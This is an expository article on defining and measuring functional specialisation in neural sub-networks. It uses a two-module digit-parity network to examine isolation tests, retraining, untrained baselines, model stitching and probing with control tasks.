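# Functional specialisation in neural sub-networks: defining it and measuring it

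## What it means for part of a network to do a sub-task

Functional specialisation is the degree to which one part of a neural network serves one piece of the network's task and not the others. A network that reads two handwritten digits and compares them might recognise each digit with a separate group of units, or it might use all its units for both. *Allocating structure to function* (Anderson and Finlay, 2014) traces a version of the idea to eighteenth-century faculty psychology, which divided the mind into separate powers, and from there to phrenology. Specialisation also matters to engineers because, as Béna and Goodman (2025) point out in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, separating functions can prevent damage to one part from disabling the whole system and makes critical points of failure easier to find.

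A module is a set of units or weights that a researcher chooses inside a larger network as a candidate sub-network. Calling the set a module implies nothing about what it does. A sub-task is a smaller problem that must be solved to do the whole task, such as recognising one of the two digits. Deciding whether a given module does a given sub-task is hard, even in a network small enough to draw on paper.

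### Units, weights and readouts

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce its output, called its activation. Activations change with each input, but weights change only during training, when an algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the correct answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The error is measured only on the final output, and the procedure does not specify what any part of the network should do, so a group of units ends up doing whatever happened to lower the error.

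A recurrent network runs for several time steps and feeds its activations at one step back into itself at the next. Its hidden state is the full list of its activations at a given step. A readout is the layer that turns a hidden state into an answer. When the answer is a digit, the readout has ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the answer is the digit with the largest output. Freezing weights means holding them at their trained values while something else, such as a new readout, trains. Chance accuracy is the accuracy expected from guessing without seeing the input, which is 0.1 if the ten digits are equally common.

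### Structure and function

Structural modularity is how much denser connections are inside modules than chance would give. The usual measure, Q, is calculated from the wiring alone, without running the network. Functional modularity concerns what the modules do and whether they do different things. A network can have high structural modularity with little functional modularity. Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation in networks whose wiring counted as very modular. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) describes the link between the two as an implicit assumption that recent work has challenged. It suggests that separate wiring gives separate functions only if the routes that signals take over several steps also respect the boundaries between modules. In a recurrent network, a signal that enters a densely wired module through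 one connection can reach every unit in it a step later.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a computation can have separable parts even if a researcher finds no specialised units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) defines functional modularity by double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which removing one part harms task 1 and spares task 2, while removing another does the reverse. The paper then shows that two computations can pass this test although the same units take part in both. The computations occupy different weighted combinations of the units' activations, so no list of units would separate them.

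For a fuller definition, Béna and Goodman go back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* set the terms of the debate in psychology, and to a later refinement by Shallice and Cooper. Fodor's list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives it, has nine features, some of which (speed, a characteristic course of development) suit minds better than small trained networks. Béna and Goodman keep four properties:

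- Sub-function: a module carries out only a piece of a more complex overall function.
- Domain specificity: it responds to and operates on only certain kinds of input.
- Separate modifiability: impairing one module does not affect how another works.
- Information encapsulation: it has restricted access to information outside its own state.

In defining encapsulation, the Encyclopedia distinguishes a system's inputs from information stored elsewhere that the system uses while it works. If that stored information counted as input, every system would be encapsulated, and the term would not distinguish any system from another. Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, warns that the psychologist Sternberg, who defined processing modules by separate modifiability, meant operations that unfold over time. Two operations can be separately modifiable without each having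 its own location.

The four properties tend to go together. Anderson and Finlay note that a module that shares neural structures with other modules is less likely to be encapsulated from them, and that a structure serving several modules is less likely to be domain specific. But they judge that few parts of the brain have all four, and that even very small lesions typically cause several deficits. Later defenders of modularity in psychology fell back on a looser notion of specialised sub-systems that evolution could modify separately. A test that measures one property gives some reason to expect the others but does not guarantee them.

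### Two digits and a parity rule

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) provides a concrete example, which Béna and Goodman developed further in their 2025 paper. A network made of two recurrent modules receives two images of handwritten digits, the first going to module 1 and the second to module 2. Every unit connects to every other unit in its module. The number of connections between the modules varies from one in each direction to all possible ones. In the 2021 version, each module has 100 units, so the maximum is 10,000 connections in each direction, and the images stay on for five time steps.

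The correct answer is the first digit if the two digits have the same parity (both even or both odd), and the second digit otherwise. For example, if the digits are 0 and 3, the correct answer is 3, because 0 is even and 3 is odd. If the second image showed a 4 instead, both digits would be even and the correct answer would be 0.

(Both papers also print the rule as a formula, and there the two cases stand the wrong way round: for 0 and 3 it gives 0, although the worked example in the 2025 paper gives 3. A formula that agrees with the words is (1 − P) × first digit + P × second digit, where P is 0 for equal parities and 1 for different ones.)

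The network can solve this if each module sends the other one bit, the parity of its digit. Sending the whole digit would take a little over three bits. Module 1 recognises the 0 and sends "even", and module 2 recognises the 3 and sends "odd", so both modules have both parities. Each module has its own readout, and the network's answer comes from whichever readout contains the largest value. Module 2 should therefore produce a high value for 3, and module 1 should produce lower values across its whole readout.

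This is how a person might design the solution, but training does not have to produce it. With plenty of connections between the modules, one can pass its whole digit to the other, which may end up recognising both. Béna and Goodman count two sub-tasks, naming the first digit and naming the second. They do not count comparing the parities, although some part of the network has to do that too.

In symbols, the hidden state h of a module at time t is

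h(t) = tanh( U·x + W·h(t−1) + C·g(t−1) + b )

where x is the image, U holds the weights from the image, W the weights inside the module, b a set of constants, and tanh is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The remaining term, C·g(t−1), is the influence of the other module: g is the other module's hidden state and C holds the connections between the two. Anyone who wants to know what a module can do without the rest of the network has to put something in place of C·g(t−1).

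The four properties are harder to apply to an actual network. Module 1 receives only the first image, so its input from outside the network is completely domain specific, even before training. It also uses a parity signal from module 2, so it is not fully encapsulated, though its recognition of its own digit might be. Damage to module 2 corrupts that signal, and module 1 may then produce its high value on the wrong occasions while still recognising the 0 perfectly. Whether that counts as an effect on "how module 1 works" depends on which sub-task is meant.

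### The obvious test and why it fails

Testing module 1 in isolation is unlikely to show whether it recognises the first digit. In such a test, a researcher would cut the connections from module 2, show module 1 a picture of a 0, and see whether its readout gives 0. In 2021 Béna and Goodman gave a three-part explanation of why this is unlikely to work.

Nobody trained module 1 on the sub-task. The network was trained to output whichever digit the parity rule selects. On the pair 0 and 3, the whole task requires low values in module 1's readout, even if its hidden state separates 0 from every other digit without error. The two readouts also compete, and on each pair training corrects only the one that won. The losing readout's values on that pair are a by-product, so a researcher who scores them as an attempt to name the digit is scoring something that training never shaped for that purpose.

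The weights in U and W were trained with the outside input, C·g(t−1), present, so setting it to zero does not put the module in a neutral state. Suppose a single connection carries a value near +1 when the second digit is odd and near −1 when it is even. Module 1 hardly ever received a zero during training, so receiving one may push its hidden state somewhere that no training example did. If the answer is then wrong, the researcher cannot tell whether the module is unable to do the sub-task or was disrupted by the unfamiliar signal.

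One way to address both problems is to train module 1 for a while to name its digit without module 2. But retraining changes what the module does, so if it then succeeds, the ability may be new. Freezing the module and retraining only its readout leaves the module unchanged, but Béna and Goodman found that this gives excellent performance even when the recurrent weights are random and untrained. The full hidden state still contains a lot of information about the image, and on a task this simple a new readout can recognise the digit by itself. A test's score on a network with random weights is its untrained baseline, and here that baseline is so high that we can learn almost nothing about the trained module from its success.

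So failure on a sub-task without retraining proves little, and success after retraining often proves little too. Béna and Goodman concede that none of the three measures they built in response is entirely satisfactory on its own. They draw some confidence from all three showing the same broad pattern, which is reasonable, though two of the three involve fitting something to the sub-task after the main training.

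### Working alone and contributing in place

The phrase "doing a sub-task" causes some confusion because it can refer either to what a module can do alone or to what it contributes when the whole network is running. The first is a matter of whether, for example, module 1 can produce the answer 0 when given only a picture of a 0. The second depends on the input. On the pair 0 and 3, the network needs module 1 only to identify its digit as even, so the answer would still be 3 if module 1 misclassified the 0 as an 8. On the pair 0 and 4, the same mistake would make the answer wrong. A module can therefore have a capacity that the network uses on some inputs and not on others, and it could in principle have one that the network never uses.

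The philosopher Robert Cummins gives an account of function in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that suits the question about contribution. On this account, a part of a system functions as, say, a pump when it can pump in that system and this capacity is part of an adequate explanation of something the whole system can do. His plainest example is an assembly line. Of the many things a worker on the line can do, the worker's function is the one that helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, the same worker may have a different function for each.

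Cummins observes that something may be capable of pumping without ever functioning as a pump. Similarly, a module's good score on a sub-task in isolation does not show that it does that sub-task in the network. A part that functions as a pump must be able to pump within its system, but it may not be able to pump outside it. A module that fails a sub-task in isolation may therefore still do it within the network.

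His example of the kidneys shows why removing a part may not reveal its function. The function of the left kidney is to eliminate waste from the blood, yet a person with a healthy right kidney does not need the left one for that. Similarly, if both modules in the two-digit network recognised the first digit, removing either one might not affect performance, and it would be wrong to conclude that neither had been recognising the digit.

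Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that biologists explain how bodies and brains operate using two other notions of function, a minimal one and one of normal, proper function, and that neither is Cummins's as he first defined it. This objection matters when someone wants to say that an organ is malfunctioning. Cummins's version is enough to distinguish capacity from contribution in a trained network, since the researcher has already said which task of the whole system needs explaining.

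Recording a module's activity does not show what it contributes either. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is what it responds to, and its projective field is its effect on what comes later. Activations reflect only the receptive field. For example, module 1's hidden state may differ for each of the ten digits while the connections to module 2 carry only the parity.

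### Four choices in every test

Anyone testing a module has to decide what replaces the outside input, where to read the answer, what may be learned during the test, and what to compare the score with. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) made different choices from those made for the two-digit network. They trained one network on five calculations with pairs of binary sequences: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). For each calculation, they kept the weights that mattered most to it, set the rest to zero, and ran the resulting network without retraining. It retained much of its accuracy on that calculation and did worse on the others.

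The result can depend on what replaces the outside input. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists the usual substitutes for an activation: zero, its average over many inputs, its own value with random noise added, or its value on a different input. In the two-digit network, a value from another pair of images would be a realistic parity signal, though possibly the wrong one, while an average might correspond to neither odd nor even. Shi and colleagues silenced weights instead of activations and left the units' constant terms unchanged, so units outside the module could still pass on a fixed signal.

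Shi and colleagues trained their network on all five calculations at once and gave each its own block of outputs, so they knew where to read the answer to a². The two-digit network has no output meant to name the first digit on every trial, so a researcher must either use the existing readout, which follows the parity rule, or attach a new one.

Tests differ in what they allow to be learned, from nothing, to a new readout or a pattern of deleted weights, to every weight in the module. Shi and colleagues changed no weights, but they chose which ones to keep by silencing each in turn, measuring the effect on the calculation in question, and keeping those that scored in roughly the top quarter. This selection still fits the module to the sub-task. When a test involves training, the length and learning rate of the training affect the score, as Béna and Goodman acknowledge about their own measures.

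The last choice is what to compare the score with. Chance accuracy for naming a digit is 10 per cent, but that can be far too low a baseline. If a network is given random pairs of digits and always reports the second, ignoring parity, it gets the two-digit task right 60 per cent of the time, because it is correct on the half of the pairs with different parities and on the tenth in which both digits are the same. In 2021 Béna and Goodman left out identical digits and certain other pairs, which brings that figure down to 50 per cent. Shi and colleagues divide the module's accuracy by that of the full network on the same calculation. However, their accuracy counts single binary digits, and guessing gets about half of those right if zeros and ones are equally common, so a module that computes nothing could still keep half of the full network's accuracy.

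## What retraining can create, restore and hide

The two-digit network had a high untrained baseline, and retraining can produce much of a test's score on other tasks and in larger networks too. It can also fail to bring out an ability that a network has.

### Random features and a trained readout

A linear readout calculates each of its outputs as a weighted sum of the module's activations plus a constant. Applied directly to two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a weighted sum cannot detect whether they differ, as the parity comparison in the two-digit network requires. The sum would have to pass some threshold when only one input is 1, so each weight must be above that threshold. The sum must not pass when both inputs are 0, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Both weights are therefore positive, and the sum also passes the threshold when both inputs are 1, although they match.

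Now add one unit with random weights, say 0.7 and 0.4 with a constant of −0.2, which outputs its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A readout that sees this unit as well as the inputs can solve the task exactly:

| First input | Second input | Random unit | 6 × first + 3 × second − 10 × unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The unit's weights are unrelated to comparing. The readout only needs the unit's output to bend somewhere among the four inputs, so that the output is not a weighted sum of them. Some random units don't bend in a useful place, but among dozens, a few usually do.

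A readout from 100 units has 101 adjustable numbers for each answer, so it can generally match any labels on 101 examples. That alone would not let it recognise new handwritten digits. But random units also tend to produce similar activations for similar images, so what the readout learns about one image applies to others like it.

This is why the retrained readout in the two-digit network did so well on random recurrent weights, though Béna and Goodman give no figure for it. The readout from a module's 100 units to ten digits has 1,010 trainable parameters, which they cut to 60 by reading from five units instead.

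A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, found the same effect in a much larger network, SynFlowNet. SynFlowNet is a generative flow network (GFlowNet) that learns to build molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients, using known chemical reactions. Its training rewarded molecules that scored well on a standard measure of drug-likeness. The researchers took 256 activations that summarise each of 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes on them. A probe is a new readout trained on a frozen network to extract chosen information. On molecules held back for testing, the probes explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in size and 59 per cent of the variation in drug-likeness, and they detected halogen atoms almost perfectly.

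Two checks seemed to support the probes. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, which is evidence against memorisation, and the scores barely changed when the test molecules had skeletons absent from the probes' training data. The researchers then built a network of the same design, left its 2.9 million weights at their random initial values, and ran the same probes on it. On every property, the untrained network's score was within 0.036 of the trained network's, on scales where 1 is perfect. For drug-likeness, which the training had rewarded, the scores were 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained. For size and weight, the untrained network scored slightly higher.

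All these properties are fixed functions of a molecule's structure, which the network receives as its input. Random layers evidently pass on enough of that structure for a probe to predict the properties. Training changed the network, since only the trained version generates good molecules, but these probes could not detect the change. The control used a single random initialisation, though other random weights would be unlikely to turn a gap of 0.005 into a large one. The control needs only the network's design, so A S and colleagues could run it after the trained weights had been lost.

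Random layers do not always do so well. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) put random, frozen layers at the bottom of an eight-layer image classifier and trained the layers above them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Accuracy dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more. Earlier work had found random filters almost as good as learned ones, but in networks of two or three layers and on a smaller dataset. Yosinski and colleagues treat this contrast cautiously because training failed to converge with three random layers, and other settings might have done much better. The untrained baseline can therefore lie anywhere from chance to the trained network's score, so a researcher has to measure it for each network.

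### Recovery after damage

Retraining can do far more when it can change a module's own weights. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) studied VGG-16, an image classifier that got 69 per cent of its ImageNet test images right. Engineers often shrink such networks by pruning. They rank the filters (sets of weights that each respond to a local pattern), delete the lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tune the remaining network by training it further. Accuracy mostly recovers, and engineers had taken this as a sign that the ranking identified filters that did not matter.

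Mittal and colleagues instead deleted half the filters in each layer at random. After fine-tuning on the full training data, the network recovered to 67.0 per cent. The best of six ranking methods reached 67.6 per cent, and four of the six did slightly worse than random deletion. Recovery was more limited when three-quarters of the filters were deleted and only a tenth of the data was used for the final fine-tuning. Random deletion then left the network at 41.5 per cent, and no ranking method did better than 43.6 per cent.

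One of their comparisons comes close to a test of specialisation. They wanted a network for 52 of the 1,000 classes and ranked the filters by their importance to those classes. After they deleted half the filters and fine-tuned the rest on the 52 classes, the network that kept the top-ranked filters scored 79.5 per cent, while one that kept a random half scored 82.0. Without the random comparison, a reader might have concluded that the top-ranked filters were a specialised module for the 52 classes.

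Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to the networks' plasticity, but the rankings may also have been poor. Even before fine-tuning, deleting filters at random did no more damage than deleting them by rank, except in the first four layers, where ranking by weight size led to less damage. Either way, a network's recovery after fine-tuning is little evidence of what the deleted filters were doing.

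Brains can recover too, sometimes without retraining. Neuroscientists can destroy a brain area permanently, which is called a lesion, or silence it temporarily with a drug. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed that temporary silencing, like a lesion, can be misleading about what an area does. A common view had been that lesions understate an area's role, because the animal has time to relearn the task using other areas, and that temporary silencing avoids this problem.

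Rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Those with lesions of the motor cortex still had the skill when they returned to the task five to ten days later. But injecting a silencing drug into the same area in five rats sharply reduced their performance. One of the five later received a lesion too, and ten days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as before.

Zebra finches showed the same pattern. Nif is a small area that sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the song. Finches with a temporarily silenced Nif produced something like the babble of young birds, but finches without Nif sang almost normally two days after the lesion.

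The rats' movements and the birds' songs returned in their old individual form without any practice in between, so relearning does not explain the difference. Recordings suggest that the songs returned because HVC recovered from losing its input from Nif. HVC's activity dropped steeply when Nif was destroyed, then climbed back over the following hours, and its pattern during song returned within days. In a simulation, HVC neurons that lost this input often failed to reach the threshold for firing, and the song recovered once each neuron adjusted its own threshold. Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour needs the area's activity but no information from it, and instructive if the area supplies information or computation not available elsewhere.

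If cutting the connections from module 2 in the two-digit network ruins module 1's digit recognition, those connections may have carried information that module 1 needed, or may only have kept its units in their normal range. An artificial network's thresholds do not adjust by themselves, so the damage lasts until somebody retrains the network. Retraining only the constants, b, would be the closest counterpart to what seems to happen in HVC. Module 1 has 100 of these, compared with 88,400 weights in U and W, so it would have much less room to learn the sub-task afresh.

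Recovery is ambiguous even in animals that do not practise. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that the lost area may never have been directly involved, or another area may have compensated for it. *Methods matter* describes a likely case of compensation. Two structures can each trigger rapid eye movements, and an animal that loses one has only temporary difficulties, but the deficit persists if it loses both.

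### When retraining misses an ability

A low score after retraining is not conclusive either. Yosinski and colleagues trained their eight-layer classifier on 500 ImageNet classes, reaching 62.5 per cent accuracy. They then froze its lower layers, reset the upper layers to random weights, and retrained them on the same classes. A good solution existed, because the old upper weights would have worked.

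With one or two frozen layers, the retrained network was as accurate as the original. Accuracy fell somewhat with three frozen layers and most with four or five, but with six or seven it was nearly as high as the original's. When the lower layers were also trained, there was no drop in accuracy.

Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to co-adaptation. During the original training, neighbouring layers changed together, and the features in one layer came to depend on particular features in the next. When the upper layers are retrained from scratch, they have to learn features that match a frozen lower layer, and training did not find them. If only the last one or two layers are new, there are fewer features to relearn. Yosinski and colleagues infer co-adaptation from the pattern of performance drops and did not measure it separately. A better training procedure might have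 found the matching features.

A module can contain what a sub-task needs and still score badly because the retraining failed to use it. This is mainly a risk when the retrained part has several layers. A single linear readout largely avoids it, because the usual error measure has no local minima worse than the best solution.

Retraining also does not erase what a network learned before. In another experiment, Yosinski and colleagues moved lower layers from a network trained on one set of 500 classes into a network for the other 500, then trained all the layers for 450,000 more steps. The resulting networks did 1.6 per cent better on average than one trained only on the second set, and longer training alone did not produce the gain. The score of a fully retrained module therefore reflects both what it could do before and what it has just learned.

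### Remove and retrain

A similar difficulty arises in testing methods that rank the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, by how much a network relies on them. A simple test is to blank out the top-ranked pixels and measure how far accuracy drops. But images with blanked-out pixels are unlike anything the network saw in training, so accuracy may drop even if the network never relied on those pixels.

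*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposed a procedure called remove and retrain. The researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then trains new networks on the altered images, repeating the training five times for each setting. If these networks do much worse than networks trained on images with the same share of pixels removed at random, the ranking found informative pixels.

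The new networks have been trained on images with blank pixels, but they are not the network the researcher wanted to understand. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value and the original network used only one of them. Removing that pixel would have made the original network less accurate, but a new network trained without it can be just as accurate because it can learn to use the other pixel. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant input is removed.

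Without retraining, the researcher cannot separate reliance on an input from the effect of unfamiliar images. Retraining removes this confound, but the result then describes what a newly trained model can do with the remaining inputs. Opinions of the procedure still differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers it one of the more defensible checks because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, although each measurement needs a full training run. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that it persistently favours blurry rankings. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) reports that its results conflict with the theory behind well-founded ranking methods and proposes a reworked version.

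For a module, the inputs to remove are the signals from the rest of the network. Setting C·g(t−1) to zero in the two-digit network is like blanking out pixels without retraining. Cutting the connections and then retraining module 1 tests whether a module of that design can learn to name a digit by itself. A module with 100 units almost certainly can learn to name handwritten digits, whatever it was doing before.

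### Joining parts of two networks

Model stitching is an attempt to keep the retraining small. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, took the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, froze both, and trained only a simple connector between them. In most of their experiments, the connector was a linear map that mixes the activations at each position in the image in the same way. They measured success by

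stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the network that supplied the upper layers.

If the penalty is close to zero, the upper layers work about as well with the borrowed layers as with their own.

Some connector is necessary, because plugging layers in directly fails even if two networks are identical except for the order of their units. Bansal and colleagues found that if all the upper layers are trained instead, the results can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. With only a linear connector, random lower layers led to a high penalty, especially when they replaced most of the network, so the connector could not fully compensate for them. Networks of the same design that started from different random weights could be joined at any layer with a penalty of at most about three percentage points. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved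 a network trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks tend to learn similar representations, meaning similar ways of encoding their inputs as activations.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can succeed even when the two networks have learned to recognise different things. They connected the lower layers of a network trained to classify plain patches of colour to the upper layers of one trained to classify grey handwritten digits. They then trained the connector on the colour patches, with each colour standing for one digit. The stitched network classified 100 per cent of the test images correctly, although none of them contained a digit. The digit network scored 99.0 per cent on its own task.

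They could even leave out the lower network. They chose a random point for each class, scattered noise around it, and fed the results to the connector as if they were activations. This worked with a digit classifier and, from the third block of layers onwards, with an ImageNet classifier, where accuracy was at least 96 per cent. At the first two blocks, accuracy stayed below 5 per cent.

The likely reason is that all these activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. The connector only has to move each cluster to where the upper layers give the desired label. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely and the clusters began to overlap. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, particularly in the later layers.

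These experiments differ from Bansal and colleagues' procedure because the connector learned a task the upper layers had not been trained on. Smith and colleagues also ran a test closer to that procedure, using digits on coloured backgrounds where the colour indicated the correct answer. A network trained to classify by colour still stitched successfully into one trained to classify by digit. But in that test, the colour network could have passed on information about shape that it did not use. The colour patches and the noise rule out that explanation because they contain no digits.

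Training the connector on something other than the final output might make stitching a more discriminating test. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training on the output is too forgiving and that requiring an exact match at the join is too strict. It proposes training the connector so that the upper layers process the borrowed activations as they normally process those from their own network. A failure would still be hard to interpret, because training may not have found the right connector.

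### Subtracting the untrained baseline

The usual correction is to repeat the whole test on a network with random weights, including any retraining, and subtract:

gain = score on the trained network − score on the untrained network.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a similar comparison for stitching, in which the borrowed layers come from a random network, to measure unwanted learning by the connector. If both runs use the same design, data and retraining, the comparison shows how much of the score can be reached without the original training. In the GFlowNet study, nearly all of the score could be reached that way.

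But a trained module can do useful work even when the gain is near zero. Suppose that module 1 separates the ten digits perfectly and the readout only has to label them, while a random module leaves most of the separation to the readout. If both score 98 per cent, the gain is zero, even though the readout had much more to learn with the random module. Subtracting one score from the other assumes that the readout learns the same amount in both cases, but how much it learns depends on the input it receives. A weaker readout can help by lowering the random module's score, which leaves room for a difference to appear.

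The gain can also be negative. Suppose training led module 1 to keep only the parity of its digit. If all digits are equally common, a readout could then name the digit correctly at most one time in five, because it would have to guess among five even or five odd digits. A readout from a random module would probably do much better, since that module discards less information. Training would have made module 1 highly specialised in parity, but the digit-naming test would show a large loss.

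The choice of random weights also matters. Béna and Goodman initialise their weights randomly between −0.1 and 0.1. Much larger weights would push many tanh units towards their limits of −1 and 1 and give the readout different features. The untrained network should therefore start from the same range as the trained one, and the researcher should average results over several random starts.

A module can show a clear gain over random weights without having learned this particular sub-task in its original training. Yosinski and colleagues found that frozen layers trained on man-made objects were worse for classifying natural things than layers trained on more similar classes, but better than random layers. Training on almost any images may produce features that are useful for many other images. A stricter comparison for module 1 would be a module of the same design trained on the same images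 to do something else, such as estimate the thickness of the pen strokes. If a new readout could classify the digits equally well from that module, module 1's advantage over random weights would come from general image processing, not from learning to recognise digits.

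## Reading the sub-task from a frozen module

Probing tests a module without cutting it off from the rest of the network. A researcher trains the network on the whole task, freezes its weights, runs it on many examples and records the module's activations on each. They then train a new readout to predict the sub-task's answer from those activations, and test it on held-out examples. In the two-digit network, the readout would receive module 1's hidden state at the last time step and be trained to predict either the first digit or the second.

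The outside input, C·g(t−1), stays in place throughout, so the method needs no substitute for it. But the score therefore does not measure what module 1 can do alone. Module 1 never receives the second image, so if a readout can reliably decode the second digit from module 1's hidden state, the information must have come through the connections from module 2.

### Bottlenecks and probing networks

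In their 2021 version of the test, Béna and Goodman put an extra layer of five units between each module and its readout. The network learned this bottleneck's weights along with all its others during the main training. To test a module, they froze everything except the 60 parameters between the bottleneck and the readout, reset those to random values, and retrained them to identify one of the two digits.

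Each bottleneck unit outputs a weighted sum of the module's 100 activations plus a constant. Whenever module 1 supplied the network's answer during the main training, its readout had to pick the right digit out of ten using only these five numbers, so training pushed them to separate the digits. Even two numbers would be enough for this, because a linear readout could pick out each digit if the ten digits occupied ten points on a circle. But the task did not reward preserving the slant or thickness of the pen strokes, and five numbers cannot carry much of a 784-pixel image. The bottleneck therefore removes most of the image detail that would let a readout from the full hidden state learn to recognise the digit itself.

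The information bottleneck, a principle for compressing a signal while keeping what it reveals about a chosen variable, inspired the five-unit layer. The layer only approximates this principle, because five real-valued activations could in theory encode a lot of information. It contains what module 1 passes to its own readout, but may leave out information that module 1 sends only to module 2. Training also corrects only the readout that won, so a module that rarely wins may have a poorly trained bottleneck and score low even if its hidden state separates the digits well.

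In 2025 Béna and Goodman replaced this with a method they call module probing. They froze the trained network and trained a separate neural network to identify one of the digits from the output of a single module. They also made the bottleneck optional.

They also changed how they turn accuracies into a measure of specialisation. The 2021 formula was

specialisation = (accuracy on own digit − accuracy on other digit) / (accuracy on own digit + accuracy on other digit).

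This is supposed to reach 1 for a fully specialised module, but a readout can guess the other digit some of the time. The 2021 data left out certain pairs, so each first digit could occur with only eight second digits. A module that encoded its own digit perfectly and nothing else would therefore allow a readout to name the other digit one time in eight, and its specialisation would be about 0.78. The 2025 version first rescales each accuracy so that chance counts as zero:

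rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b), where b = 0.1 for ten digits.

A module's specialisation is then its rescaled accuracy on the first digit minus that on the second. For example, accuracies of 0.98 and 0.28 rescale to 0.98 and 0.20, so the module's specialisation is 0.78. The whole network's specialisation is half the distance between the two modules' values, so it reaches 1 only if they specialise fully in opposite digits.

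Even an untrained module can score well on its own digit, so the lower of the two accuracies is often more informative. Béna and Goodman describe module probing as similar in spirit to measuring how much irrelevant information a module has discarded. But a low score on the other digit may also be due to the wiring. If each module receives only its own image and a single connection runs in each direction between them, little of the other image can reach module 1. An untrained network with this wiring would therefore look specialised too, and using chance accuracy as the base value does not correct for that. Applying the same formula to untrained networks with the same wiring would show how much of the specialisation came from training.

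### Control tasks

The main objection to probing is that the new readout may be doing the sub-task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the network. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. These labels follow no rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

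| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn almost any arbitrary labelling, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Such probes are usually restrained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout did not reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

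Selectivity also separated trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy did. A linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained layer that received the same word representations, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity is easier to read from the untrained layer, and a probe can often predict a word's part of speech by recognising the word. On the trained layer, the probe had to rely more on something that ELMo had learned.

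Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to this one. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. This makes the control task rather trivial, since the best strategy is to memorise the labels and guess the most frequent one for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method of probing a language model by prompting it scored 74.5 per cent on a control task. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's results partly support this doubt. If words are easier to identify in one layer than another, any word-by-word labelling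 will be easier to learn there, so accuracy on the control task depends on the layer as well as the probe.

The same method would not work for the two-digit network, because the same image of a handwritten digit hardly ever appears twice. No probe, however powerful, could predict the labels of new images if each image had its own random label. If each digit had a random label instead, with every 0 counted as a 7, for example, the control would be exactly as easy as the real task.

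A control can instead target a shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity compared with the shuffled labels, averaging 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. The underlying score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

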